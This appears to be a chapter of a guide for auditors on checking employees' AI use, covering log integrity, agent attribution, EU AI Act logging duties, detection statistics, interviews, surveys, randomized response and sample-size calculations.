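An auditor also needs to know whether anyone could have removed or altered log entries. The auditor can start by listing everyone who can delete conversations, shorten the retention period, turn logging off or edit an exported file. If the compliance manager who signed the attestation is on the list, the log is weaker evidence for it.

Some systems keep a record when someone turns off logging or deletes data. When an administrator turns off Anthropic's activity recording for an account that programs use, the log keeps an entry showing who did it and when. If a user deletes a Claude chat, the text is gone, but the chat stays on the list with the time of deletion. Suppose a broker's claims team deleted 30 chats on the afternoon the broker announced an audit. The auditor could not read the chats but would have good reason to interview their owners.

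Cryptography can make changes easier to detect. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a record, and changing a single character of the record produces a different code. In a *hash chain*, the system calculates each code from the new record and the previous code:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n − 1)),

where H is the hash function. Altering record 37 changes its code and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the entire chain, however, so the auditor needs an earlier code that this person cannot change. If the broker's IT manager sent the latest code to the auditor every Friday, nobody could rewrite the previous weeks without producing a mismatch.

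An *append-only* log accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. OpenAI describes the log files it supplies to business customers as immutable, though a customer can still edit a downloaded copy. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a signed, append-only log that customers can check themselves, which is stronger evidence. But that log records when Anthropic's staff view a customer's content, so it would not show how the broker's employees use Claude.

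None of these methods can reveal an event that the system never recorded, so even a perfect hash chain would have lacked the entries missing from Copilot's log.

Financial auditors deal with the risk of altered records partly by asking a bank to confirm a balance directly, rather than relying on a statement from the client. Auditors of AI logs can similarly run the vendor's export themselves, note the exact query terms and store a hash of each record. Comparing this copy with the one management supplied will show whether management's copy is missing any entries. The vendor's copy is independent of management, but it still contains any mistakes the vendor made.

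### Which agent did it

Suppose the broker now has three agents, and all of them log in as "finance-service". At 02:14, that account changes a supplier's bank details. The log correctly records the account, but the auditor doesn't know which agent made the change, which version of it was running, or who started it.

Some products' logs identify the agent involved. Copilot's audit record has fields for an agent's name, ID and version. When a scheduled task runs in the cloud version of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the session record identifies both the agent and the person who initiated the run. The record omits the task's name and schedule, and Anthropic offers no export that lists all of an organization's scheduled tasks. An auditor could therefore find past runs but miss a task scheduled to start next month.

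When several AI agents share a login, the usage log may not show which one made a change. The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own login. For changes already made, the auditor can compare the time of the change with each agent's schedule and records. Suppose three agents share a login and the log shows a change at 02:14. If only one agent was running then, that is strong evidence that it made the change. If two were running, the auditor should report that the records don't show which one made the change.

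A *trace* makes such work easier by linking all the steps of one run. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from software, records each step as a *span*, which includes its start time, its end time and a reference to the step that caused it. All the spans in a run share a trace ID. In the bank-details case, one span might show the agent reading an email, the next a call to the model, and the third the change in the payment system. The auditor could follow the change back to the email that prompted it, even though three different programs did the work. *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* shows that Salesforce has also adopted this format for its agents.

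Traces depend on the organization setting them up. According to Anthropic, Cowork exports no OpenTelemetry data until an administrator provides a destination, and Claude Code has to be configured separately. An organization that has set up only Cowork may mistakenly believe it is collecting data from both. The organization also runs the system that receives the data, so the auditor has to test who can alter the data. If an intermediate program does not pass on the trace ID, the record breaks into pieces that the auditor must match by time.

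### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of these logs will be compulsory. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

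The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Auditors should confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Most office use of AI falls outside these articles. An assistant that helps the broker's staff draft letters would not normally be high-risk, but a system that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life or health insurance could be. Where the duty applies, a vendor's default settings may not satisfy it. A 30-day log is too short unless the company exports it, and 180 days is slightly less than six months.

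### Labels in software code

When logs are missing, the work itself may contain evidence of AI use. Programmers save changes to software in *commits*, each with a date, an author and a message. Some coding agents add a line to the message listing themselves as a co-author. Searching for these lines is quick and can reveal a coding tool missing from the AI inventory.

A label is fairly good evidence that an agent took part, but it does not show how much of the code the agent wrote. A missing label is weak evidence that a person worked alone, because developers can turn labels off and code copied from a chat window will not have one. Labels can also disappear when a team combines several commits into one.

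Git, the most widely used system for storing commits, calculates each commit's ID from its contents, its message and the previous commit's ID, forming a hash chain. If a developer removes a label from an old commit, the IDs of that commit and all later ones change, and the auditor can detect this by comparing them with the IDs in an older backup.

### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Auditors can also look for statistical signs of AI in text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), by Liang and colleagues, did this for peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. The method compares how often certain words occur in reviews from before ChatGPT's release with how often they occur in reviews that a model wrote. It then treats a new set of reviews as a mixture,

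(1 − α) × human text + α × AI text,

and finds the share α that best explains the words observed.

When Liang and colleagues tested the method on known mixtures of human and AI reviews, their estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the correct share. For four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text. These figures reflect the models and reviewers of that time. Newer models use different words, so an auditor could not apply the same word counts to letters from 2026.

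Such methods work better for groups than for individuals because an auditor can correct a group's total for the detector's expected errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human letters and correctly flags a share *t* of AI-written ones. If it flags a share *q* of all letters, the estimated share that AI wrote is

(q − f) / (t − f).

The broker could measure *f* on letters from before 2022 and *t* on letters that staff write with an assistant for the test. If *f* is 3 percent, *t* is 80 percent, and the detector flags 160 of 2,000 recent letters, then *q* is 8 percent and the estimate is 6.5 percent, or about 130 letters. But people would have written about 56 of the 160 flagged letters without an assistant. Although the estimate for the group could be quite good, accusing an employee of using AI because the detector flagged a letter would be wrong about one time in three.

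Employees who rely on standard phrases or write in a second language may trigger the detector far more often than the average colleague. The group estimate is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate, *f*. If *f* were 5 percent instead of 3, the same 160 flags would imply that AI wrote only 4 percent of the letters. The auditor should therefore measure *f* on the same kind of letter and report a range.

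Code can be harder to classify than prose, because many teams run programs that rewrite everyone's code in the same style. Detectors for both code and text also cannot show whether the author used the approved assistant or a banned one. If a detector flags far more of a claims team's letters than the team's sessions with the approved assistant could explain, the auditor has a reason to examine the team. To investigate a letter, the auditor can check its version history for a long passage that appeared all at once, look for a matching session in the approved assistant's log, and ask the author how they wrote it.

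## Interviews and surveys of staff

Employees can explain what usage logs don't record. A log may show that a claims handler at an insurance broker asked the approved AI assistant to assess an injury claim, but the handler has to explain why, and whether the answer affected the settlement. Staff can also describe workarounds on their own devices. For example, if the broker blocks other assistants on its laptops, a handler might photograph the screen with a private phone and upload the picture to a personal AI account.

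Employees also know whether people follow a control in practice. The payment system may record a manager's approval before every payment the invoice agent makes, as the policy requires, but the manager may admit in an interview to approving each morning's batch without opening it.

### How accurately people report their own use

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021), the largest comparison of what people report with what they did, predates today's AI assistants. It combined studies that measured people's use of phones, social media and other digital media both by asking them and by logging it. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation between self-reports and logs was 0.38, so self-reports account for only about 14 percent of the variation in logged use.

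Group averages were often wrong too. The average self-report fell within 5 percent of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. Of the rest, 23 were overestimates and 23 were underestimates, so an auditor can't correct self-reports by adding a fixed percentage. Some of the error may come from the logs, which can include background activity.

Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, found almost the same correlation, 0.37, for AI at work. They asked product managers at Microsoft how often they used generative AI and compared the answers with logged queries to Microsoft 365 Copilot. But the question covered all generative AI tools, while the logs covered only one. Someone who used another tool every day and Copilot once a month could have answered accurately and still lowered the correlation. Some participants may also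 have exaggerated their use, since Microsoft encouraged it and one participant described colleagues publicizing trivial uses to appear relevant.

People seem to report whether they used AI more accurately than what they used it for. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers at Middlebury College let a randomly chosen group of students use AI while learning about a topic, and gave them ChatGPT accounts. Permission raised the share of students using AI by 66 percentage points according to the logs, and by 61 points according to students' own reports about a week later. But the logs showed that 29 percent of the students who were allowed AI had it draft text, while only 17 percent reported this. A language model classified the conversations, so part of that gap could be classification error.

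Anthropic (2025) found a difference in the same direction when it interviewed professionals. Sixty-five percent said AI mainly worked with them on tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but only 47 percent of the tasks in its analysis of Claude conversations fit that description. This evidence is weaker because the two samples contained different people, and some users may rework an answer after the chat ends.

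Self-reports may still be useful for comparing large groups. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of European workers who reported using AI and the share of companies that did, across 303 combinations of industry and country. Individuals' random mistakes tend to cancel out in such averages, but the correlation doesn't establish that either set of percentages is right, because mistakes in the same direction would remain.

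### Shame, forgetting and reports about colleagues

One reason answers err in the same direction is *social desirability bias*, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Ling, Kale and Imas studied it in *Underreporting of AI use* by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 percent reported using AI, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that the two figures should be similar, because the students and their peers belong to the same population. When the researchers asked students to explain the gap, most cited shame and worries about seeming unable to do the work.

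The broadcaster KQED notes that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. A student with three friends who constantly talk about ChatGPT may conclude that nearly everyone uses it. The comparison didn't include usage logs, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used both a survey and chat logs to study people who take part in paid research through the website Prolific. Of 504 workers asked whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, 11 percent said yes. In a separate group of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and shared their chat histories, 68 percent had done so. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT that often, so if the people who shared their histories were typical of weekly users, at least 43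 percent of the surveyed workers should have answered yes.

Forgetting could explain much of this difference. The people who shared their histories had made about 1,750 submissions each and had used ChatGPT on 1 percent of them. Someone who asked ChatGPT a single question during a study two years ago may honestly answer "never". The 68 percent figure may also be somewhat too high, because a model was used to label which chats had helped with a study, and one wrong label was enough to count a person as a user.

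It is therefore better for the broker's auditor to ask handlers whether they used AI last week than whether they have ever used it. It is also worth asking what their colleagues use, because handlers can answer that with less embarrassment. The answers can point to a tool or a team, but the auditor should not turn them into a percentage, since ten handlers may all have the same colleague in mind.

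### Choosing whom to interview

The auditor should divide the workforce into groups, such as claims, finance, sales and IT, and draw names at random from each. Payroll usually omits contractors, so the auditor should add them from supplier invoices and the list of login accounts. Managers should not choose or replace interviewees. If someone refuses or is on leave, the auditor records this and draws another name.

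The auditor then adds people identified through other evidence, such as the owner of a service account or an employee who asked the IT department for a tool and was refused. Their answers need to be counted separately from those of the randomly chosen staff. Suppose two of eight randomly chosen claims handlers report using an unapproved assistant, and so do all three handlers whom the auditor picked because of suspicious expense claims. Reporting this as five of eleven handlers would exaggerate how common the use is.

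Each group should include junior staff, who often do the work that senior staff describe. Executives belong in the sample because they handle sensitive documents, may be exempt from the usual controls, and may have assistants who use AI on their behalf.

Contractors may never have mentioned their AI use because nobody asked. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 39 percent of the freelancers interviewed disclosed AI use only when a client asked, and 7 percent would not disclose it at all. The auditor should ask contractors directly whether they use AI and check whether their contracts restrict it.

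### Conducting the interview

Managers should not attend staff interviews. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who hide their AI use from managers but discuss it openly with peers. They include consultants on fixed-price contracts who don't tell clients how much time they save. Even without managers present, staff may hold back because the auditor is not a peer either.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) drew on video calls of 10 to 30 minutes with staff at a software organization. The interviewers asked about tools, frequency of use, sensitive data, knowledge of the policy and a recent task. An auditor can start with the task. Employees asked whether they follow the AI policy may give the official answer, but to show how they wrote a particular letter, they have to reconstruct what happened. The interviewers also asked where AI performs poorly. A claims handler who knows how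 a banned assistant garbles policy numbers has probably used it or heard about it from a colleague who has.

The auditor should choose the piece of work, for example the third letter the handler sent last Tuesday, because the handler might otherwise pick one written without AI. The handler then opens the source documents, the tools and the letter's version history and shows step by step how they wrote it. A letter that reads as if a person wrote it is little proof that AI wasn't used, since participants in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) described removing signs of AI as one of the skills needed to use it at work.

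Next, the auditor can ask to see the history of any AI account the employee used for work, including a personal one. Many will decline. In the earlier study from which Sehgal and colleagues recruited, only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. An employee may also feel unable to refuse someone the employer hired, so the auditor should promise not to report refusals to management. The auditor should treat a refusal as missing evidence rather than a sign of guilt.

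Personal AI accounts can contain questions about illness, money or family. The employee should therefore keep control of the screen and search only for work terms, such as a client's name. The auditor notes the date, the tool and the type of data, but does not copy the chat. If the search finds nothing, the employee may still have deleted relevant chats or used another account. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 312 of the 408 people used at least one other AI service more than once a month.

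Finally, the auditor checks at least one claim from each interview against a record, choosing a claim that the record could contradict.

| What the employee tells the auditor | Record to check | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "I summarized a file with the approved assistant on Tuesday." | The assistant's usage log | No session on that day |
| "I haven't opened any other assistant on this laptop this month." | Browser history and gateway log | A visit to another assistant |
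| "I read every invoice before I approve the payment." | Payment system | Forty approvals in one minute |
| "IT refused my request for a tool." | Help-desk tickets | No request, or an approved one |

When checking an employee's interview claims against IT records, the auditor should request the whole team's records for the week in question, because requesting one person's records could reveal who said what. One failed check may only mean that the employee got a date wrong. But if claims from four of 20 interviews turn out to be false, the auditor should give less weight to other findings supported only by interviews.

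### Surveys and the people who do not answer

A survey can reach all 400 of the broker's employees, including those the auditor has no time to interview, but its wording has to be specific. The European survey behind *From Exposure to Adoption* asked about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". That description could cover tools other than assistants, and would miss AI that workers don't notice inside other software. The broker's survey could instead list each common assistant and the AI button in the claims software, and ask which of them the employee used for work in the past seven days.

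Low response rates are a bigger problem. Only 17 percent of the product managers whom Ulloa and colleagues contacted completed their survey. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that 15.8 percent of one company's employees answered an anonymous survey about AI tools, although the invitation encouraged skeptics to take part. Three percent of respondents had used no company-paid AI tool, a share consistent with the rest of the company. This suggests that the survey did not miss non-users of those tools disproportionately, but auditors could not run the same check for tools the company has no record of.

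If 60 of the broker's employees respond and three admit to using an unapproved assistant, the rate among respondents is 5 percent. The rate for the whole firm could be anywhere from under 1 percent, if none of the other 340 employees used one, to 86 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range. The auditor can narrow it by interviewing a random sample of the employees who did not respond.

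### Randomized response

Some survey methods let employees answer a sensitive question without revealing whether they broke a rule. In *randomized response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each employee privately uses a random device, such as a spinner. With probability *p*, the spinner selects the statement "I used an unapproved assistant for work last month." Otherwise, it selects "I did not use an unapproved assistant for work last month." The employee answers only "yes" or "no" to the selected statement, and nobody else knows which statement it was.

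If π is the share of employees who used an unapproved assistant, the expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If *p* is 0.7 and 46 percent of respondents answer "yes", the estimate is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.4, or 40 percent.

The protection is partial. In this example, about 61 percent of those who answered "yes" used an unapproved assistant, compared with 22 percent of those who answered "no". Setting *p* closer to 0.5 would protect employees better but make the estimate less precise. At exactly 0.5, the answers would contain no information about anyone, and the formula would divide by zero.

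Even if all 400 employees took part, the spinner's randomness would give the estimate a margin of error of about 11 percentage points (at 95 percent confidence). If 12 employees (3 percent) used unapproved assistants, the auditor could not distinguish that from zero. For the 40 claims handlers alone, the margin of error would exceed 35 points.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. Some will answer "no" whatever the spinner selects, because "yes" feels like a confession. If one employee in ten did this, regardless of their actual AI use, the expected estimate in the example would fall from 40 to 28.5 percent. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) warns that methods for reducing social desirability bias can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. The spinner may well have this effect if employees wonder why the company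 needs it.

### List experiments

A *list experiment* estimates how many employees have used unapproved AI assistants without asking any of them directly. The auditor randomly divides employees into two groups and gives one a list of harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week." The other group receives the same list plus a statement about having used an unapproved assistant. Everyone reports how many statements are true, but not which ones. If the averages are 2.1 for the shorter list and 2.5 for the longer one, the difference of 0.4 implies that 40 percent used an unapproved assistant.

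According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), this calculation assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others, and that people report their totals truthfully. Auditors also need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because someone for whom every statement is true reveals the sensitive answer by giving the maximum count. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used the method to study attitudes, explains that a very short list makes this more likely, while a very long one is hard to remember and adds random variation. Sehgal and colleagues tested candidate statements in two pilots, then built each list from one statement that many people endorsed, one that some endorsed and one that few endorsed. Only about 1 percent of the people who saw the sensitive statement gave the maximum count.

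The main weakness for a firm like the broker is the wide margin of error. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1. The 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 20 percentage points either way, so a survey of the entire firm would give a range of 20 to 60 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 3,100 people in each group.

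A *double-list* design uses respondents more efficiently. Everyone answers two different lists, and the researcher adds the sensitive statement to one of them at random, then averages the two resulting estimates. Sehgal and colleagues gave it to 1,996 Prolific workers and estimated that 14.2 percent had used AI on a study, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9.7 to 18.7. Their direct question to 504 people gave 11.3 percent, with a narrower interval of 8.7 to 14.3 despite the smaller sample. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence that hiding individual answers led more people to admit AI use. Neither method detects AI use that respondents have forgotten.

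Both indirect methods also leave the auditor unable to tell which employees to talk to next. They make the most sense in organizations with thousands of staff, for a single question that people have strong reasons to answer falsely. The broker's auditor would learn more from a direct anonymous survey and 20 good interviews.

### Confidentiality and fear of punishment

Nobody can connect an answer in an anonymous survey to a person, but in a confidential interview the auditor knows who is speaking and agrees to limit who else finds out. Before the interview starts, the auditor should explain what will go into the report, who can read the notes, and which disclosures cannot stay confidential. For example, if a handler reveals that a client's medical records are in a personal AI account, the broker may have a legal duty to tell the regulator or the client. The auditor can often leave the handler's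 name out of the report, but should not promise that colleagues won't be able to guess it.

People sometimes admit to breaking AI rules when the listener has no power over them. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. Five of the eight said they used it anyway. Participants described a choice between hiding their use and working more slowly, so confidential interviews can also reveal that staff need an approved tool. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 surveyed users said they had kept AI use secret. Staff will probably be less candid with an auditor paid by their employer than these participants were with researchers.

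It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a promise of no penalty made people answer honestly. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked survey participants whether they had used AI to fill out the survey and told them the answer would not affect their pay. None of the participants recruited through Prolific said yes, compared with 38.8 percent of those recruited through MTurk. The Prolific result may be close to the truth, since Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in only 1 percent of Prolific submissions. The researchers suspect that some MTurk participants chose answers at random.

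### Amnesties and reporting channels

An *amnesty* replaces a general reassurance with a specific promise that management will not punish past violations if employees disclose them by a certain date. The auditor can recommend an amnesty, but someone with authority over discipline has to grant it. For the broker, the terms might read:

> Until 31 August 2026, employees may tell the data protection officer about any unapproved AI tool they used for work before 1 August. The company asks them to give the tool, the approximate dates and the type of data. It will not discipline anyone for use they disclose, or consider it in decisions about pay or promotion. This promise does not cover deliberate theft or sale of client data. The company may have to notify clients or regulators, but will not name employees unless the law requires it.

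The company should preserve its logs before announcing the amnesty, in case employees delete their chats. It should also offer an approved tool that does the same job as the banned assistant. Otherwise, employees may admit to using the banned one and soon return to it. Repeated amnesties could encourage people to break the rules and wait for the next one.

The number of disclosures is a minimum for unapproved use. The auditor can get some idea of what the amnesty missed by comparing the disclosures with existing records. If network logs show that six claims handlers contacted an unapproved assistant in June and only two come forward, the other four may be hiding work use, though not everyone who contacts an assistant uses it for work. Disclosures about AI use on private phones can be especially valuable because the company's logs would not have shown that use.

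A *protected reporting channel* operates all year and lets employees report what others do. It could reveal that a supervisor told a junior handler to use the supervisor's personal AI account. Reports should therefore go to someone outside the employee's chain of command, such as the data protection officer or an outside firm. The channel should accept anonymous reports and give each reporter a case number and password so that they can answer follow-up questions without being identified.

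The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, and prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including data protection law. Using an unapproved AI assistant may break only the company's own policy, which the Directive doesn't cover, so the company should extend the same protection in writing to people who report such use.

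To find out whether the protection works, the auditor can ask for each AI-related report from the past two years, the action that followed, and any later change in the reporter's pay, duties or employment. If there are no reports, the auditor can ask interviewees whether they know the channel exists and whether they would use it.

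## Sample sizes, missed tools and conflicting sources

An auditor who interviews 60 employees and finds no violation still has to work out what that means for everyone else. Take an invented engineering consultancy with 2,000 employees, which allows one AI assistant and forbids staff to put client documents into any other. In October 2026, its auditor tests three assertions about September:

1. No employee put a client document into an unapproved assistant.
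2. The approved assistant's log recorded every session.
3. The AI inventory listed every AI tool that employees used for work.

### How many people to interview

For the assertion about client documents, the auditor interviews employees at random. Let *p* be the share of employees who broke the rule. The chance that one randomly chosen person did not break it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of *n* people did is (1 − p)^n. The auditor decides in advance on β, the largest acceptable chance of missing the problem, sets (1 − p)^n equal to β, and solves for *n*:

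n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p).

At 95 percent confidence, β is 0.05. To rule out a violation rate of 5 percent, the auditor needs 59 interviews without a violation (ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, rounded up). Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 such interviews.

"Rule out" here means that if 5 percent of employees had broken the rule, a random sample of 59 would include none of them less than 5 percent of the time. As with any search that finds nothing, the auditor's confidence that the rate is below 5 percent also depends on how likely that was before sampling, so the result alone does not make the auditor 95 percent sure.

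At this firm, 5 percent is 100 people and 1 percent is 20. So even if 299 interviews found no violators, there could still be a dozen, and only a search of the whole workforce could show that there were none.

The formula assumes a very large population. In a firm of 2,000, the interviews cover a noticeable part of the workforce, so an exact calculation reduces the number needed from 299 to 277. The reduction is larger in a small firm. The insurance broker with 400 employees would need 211 interviews to rule out 1 percent, which is still more than half its staff.

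Financial auditors set *p* at the highest failure rate they could tolerate. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests that 5 percent or less may be reasonable when the auditor relies on the sample alone to test a control, and 10 percent or more when the auditor also has other evidence. An audit guide from the US housing department (HUD, 2011) gives sample sizes of 48 for 5 percent and 23 for 10 percent, at 90 percent confidence and if the auditor finds no exceptions. The formula gives 45 and 22.

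These rates may be too high for client documents, because uploading a client's drawings to an unapproved assistant is itself the harm. A missing payment approval is different, since the PCAOB notes that it does not necessarily mean the payment was wrong. The consultancy's auditor accepts a 5 percent rate for the workforce as a whole but interviews all eight people who work on defense contracts. The PCAOB likewise recommends examining every item that is too important to leave to sampling, and these items are not counted as part of the sample.

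### When an interview fails to reveal a user

The PCAOB distinguishes *sampling risk*, the risk that a sample differs from the population, from *nonsampling risk*, which remains even if the auditor examines everything. An auditor who interviewed all 2,000 employees would eliminate sampling risk, but some of them could still lie or forget.

If an interview reveals a violator with probability *s*, the chance that a randomly chosen interview uncovers a violation falls from *p* to *ps*, and the formula becomes

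n = ln(β) / ln(1 − ps).

If interviews reveal only half of the real users, *s* is 0.5, and ruling out a rate of 5 percent takes 119 interviews instead of 59.

| Rate to rule out | Employees at this firm | Interviews if every violator admits it | Interviews if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 100 | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 40 | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 20 | 299 | 598 |

The auditor can get a rough estimate of *s* from people whose use is already known. The data protection officer picks 24 employees whose gateway records show long sessions with an unapproved assistant and adds them to the interview schedule without telling the interviewer who they are. Twelve mention the assistant. That suggests *s* is 50 percent, but with only 24 people the true figure could plausibly be from 29 to 71 percent. At 29 percent, the auditor would need 206 interviews. People who use private phones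 may be even less candid, since they know the firm has no record to contradict them. It is also easier to admit using an unapproved assistant than to admit giving it a client's drawings.

The auditor decides on 119 interviews and reports the assumption behind that number. Three of the 119 people interviewed say they used an unapproved assistant in September, for tasks such as tidying up an email. None reports giving it a client document.

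Nine of the people originally drawn declined to take part. The auditor replaced them, which restored the number of interviews but provided no information about the nine. When an auditor cannot examine certain items, the PCAOB's test is to treat them as failures and see whether the conclusion changes. Nine violators among the original 119 would be 7.6 percent, above the tolerable rate, so the auditor needs other evidence about them. With the data protection officer's agreement, the IT department checks the nine laptops' browser histories for visits to unapproved assistants and finds none. This helps, but it does not cover their phones.

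Had one interviewee admitted a violation, the assertion that nobody broke the rule would have been false, and the sample would only have helped to estimate how many people did. For this, auditors can use a table from the American Institute of CPAs, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. With 60 items and no violations, the upper limit on the rate is 4.9 percent. With one violation it is 7.7 percent, and with two it is 10.2. (These figures assume that every test detects the violation.)

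If an auditor finds one violation and continues interviewing, the limit drops below 5 percent again after 93 interviews in total, provided no more violations turn up. But extending the sample gives the firm a second chance to pass. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, an auditor willing to do this would wrongly pass the firm about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5. Auditors should therefore decide before the first interview whether they will extend the sample, and allow for it in the calculation.

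Interviewing whole teams saves time but provides less information per interview, because teammates tend to use the same tools. To account for this, survey statisticians divide the number of interviews by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' answers. If ρ is 0.3, interviewing 12 teams of ten provides about as much information as interviewing 32 people chosen individually at random.

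### Sixty known sessions in the log

The same arithmetic applies to the approved assistant's log. The auditor runs 60 browser sessions on company laptops in several offices at different times of day, and finds all 60 in the log with the correct user and time. The auditor can then be 95 percent confident that the log misses less than about 4.9 percent of such sessions.

The limit applies only to the routes the auditor tried. Sixty browser sessions provide no evidence about the phone app or programs that use an API key. If the auditor had divided the 60 sessions equally among four routes, each route would have had only 15 tests, and its own limit would have been about 18 percent.

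The calculation also treats each session as a separate chance to find a fault, but logging faults often affect only one kind of action, as Datadog found with changes to Copilot Studio agents. If the log omits every session with a file upload, 60 sessions without an upload will not reveal the fault. Testing ten different actions may therefore be more useful than repeating one action 50 times.

The auditor held these sessions in October, but the assertion is about September. To apply the result to September, the auditor needs the log's configuration history and any fault notices from the vendor.

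### Estimating how many tools nobody found

For the inventory, the auditor compiles two lists of AI tools that employees used for work in September. The first list, drawn from network records after removing background traffic and private use, has 60 tools. The second, drawn from expense claims and interviews, has 40. Twenty-four tools appear on both lists, so the auditor has found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different tools.

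The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many tools neither search found. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Here, the network records "marked" 24 of the 40 tools on the second list, or 60 percent. If they also caught 60 percent of all the tools in use, then the 60 tools they caught are 60 percent of the total:

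N = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

About 24 tools are therefore still missing. (It is a coincidence that this equals the overlap.) The simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

N = (60 + 1)(40 + 1) / (24 + 1) − 1 = 99.

Chance alone gives this estimate a 95 percent range of roughly 81 to 117.

Both formulas assume that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. This assumption usually fails for AI tools. A popular assistant produces a lot of network traffic and also shows up in expense claims and interviews, while a niche program that two engineers use to check drawings may not turn up in any search.

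This can make the estimate far too low. The firm might really have 40 popular tools and 200 rare ones. If each search finds 75 percent of the popular tools, or 30, an average of 22.5 appear on both lists. If the network records reveal 15 percent of the rare tools, or 30, and expenses and interviews reveal 5 percent, or 10, an average of 1.5 appear on both lists. The two lists then contain 60 and 40 tools, with 24 in common, as the auditor observed, but the firm has 240 tools instead of the estimated 100.

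Estimating popular and rare tools separately would avoid the problem in principle, but the overlap among rare tools might be only one or two. An overlap of one would give an estimate of 300 for that group, and an overlap of two would give 150. It is usually better to report the combined estimate and explain that the true number is probably higher.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. The same tool may appear under its company's name in an expense claim and under its website in the network log, so the auditor counts it as two. If the lists had 30 tools in common and the auditor missed six of the matches, the estimate would rise from 80 to 100. Lists also overlap less than they should when they cover different periods or come from searches that find opposite kinds of use, such as network records and interviews about private phones.

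The people compiling the two lists should not see each other's results until both have finished. If an interviewer asks about each tool in the network log, the lists will overlap heavily and the formula will underestimate the number of missing tools.

The inventory lists 45 tools. Four were not in use in September, and the two searches found all of the other 41. Finding those 41 is weak evidence that the searches missed little, because listed tools run on company accounts and somebody has paid for most of them, which makes them the easiest to find. The inventory omits the other 35 of the 76 tools, and this omission is what matters for the assertion.

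### What each source can establish

The ratings below apply to a typical organization and assume that the auditor has checked where each record came from.

| Source | That particular use happened | That a list of tools is complete | That someone approved the use | That no client documents went into unapproved tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management attestation | Weak | Weak, unless it describes a search | Weak | Weak, unless it describes a search |
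| AI inventory | Weak: a listed tool may be idle | None: this is the list under test | Fair, if it names the approver | None |
| Network records | Fair: contact, but not its purpose | Strong for company devices and networks | None | Weak without content |
| Device records | Fair | Fair | None | Weak |
| Account and API key records | Fair | Strong for agents on company accounts | Fair | Weak |
| Payment records | Weak: purchase, but not use | Fair for paid tools | Fair for the purchase | None |
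| Vendor usage logs | Strong for company accounts | None for other tools | Weak | None for other tools |
| Traces in finished work | Fair for groups, weak for one document | Fair for coding tools | None | None |
| Interviews | Strong if the person admits it | Fair for tools people remember | Fair | Weak if everyone denies it |
| Anonymous survey | Fair for a rate | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Known test actions | None | Strong for a log, on the routes tried | None | None, but they measure how well a search works |

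None of these sources is strong evidence of approval, for which the auditor needs a dated record of the approval itself.

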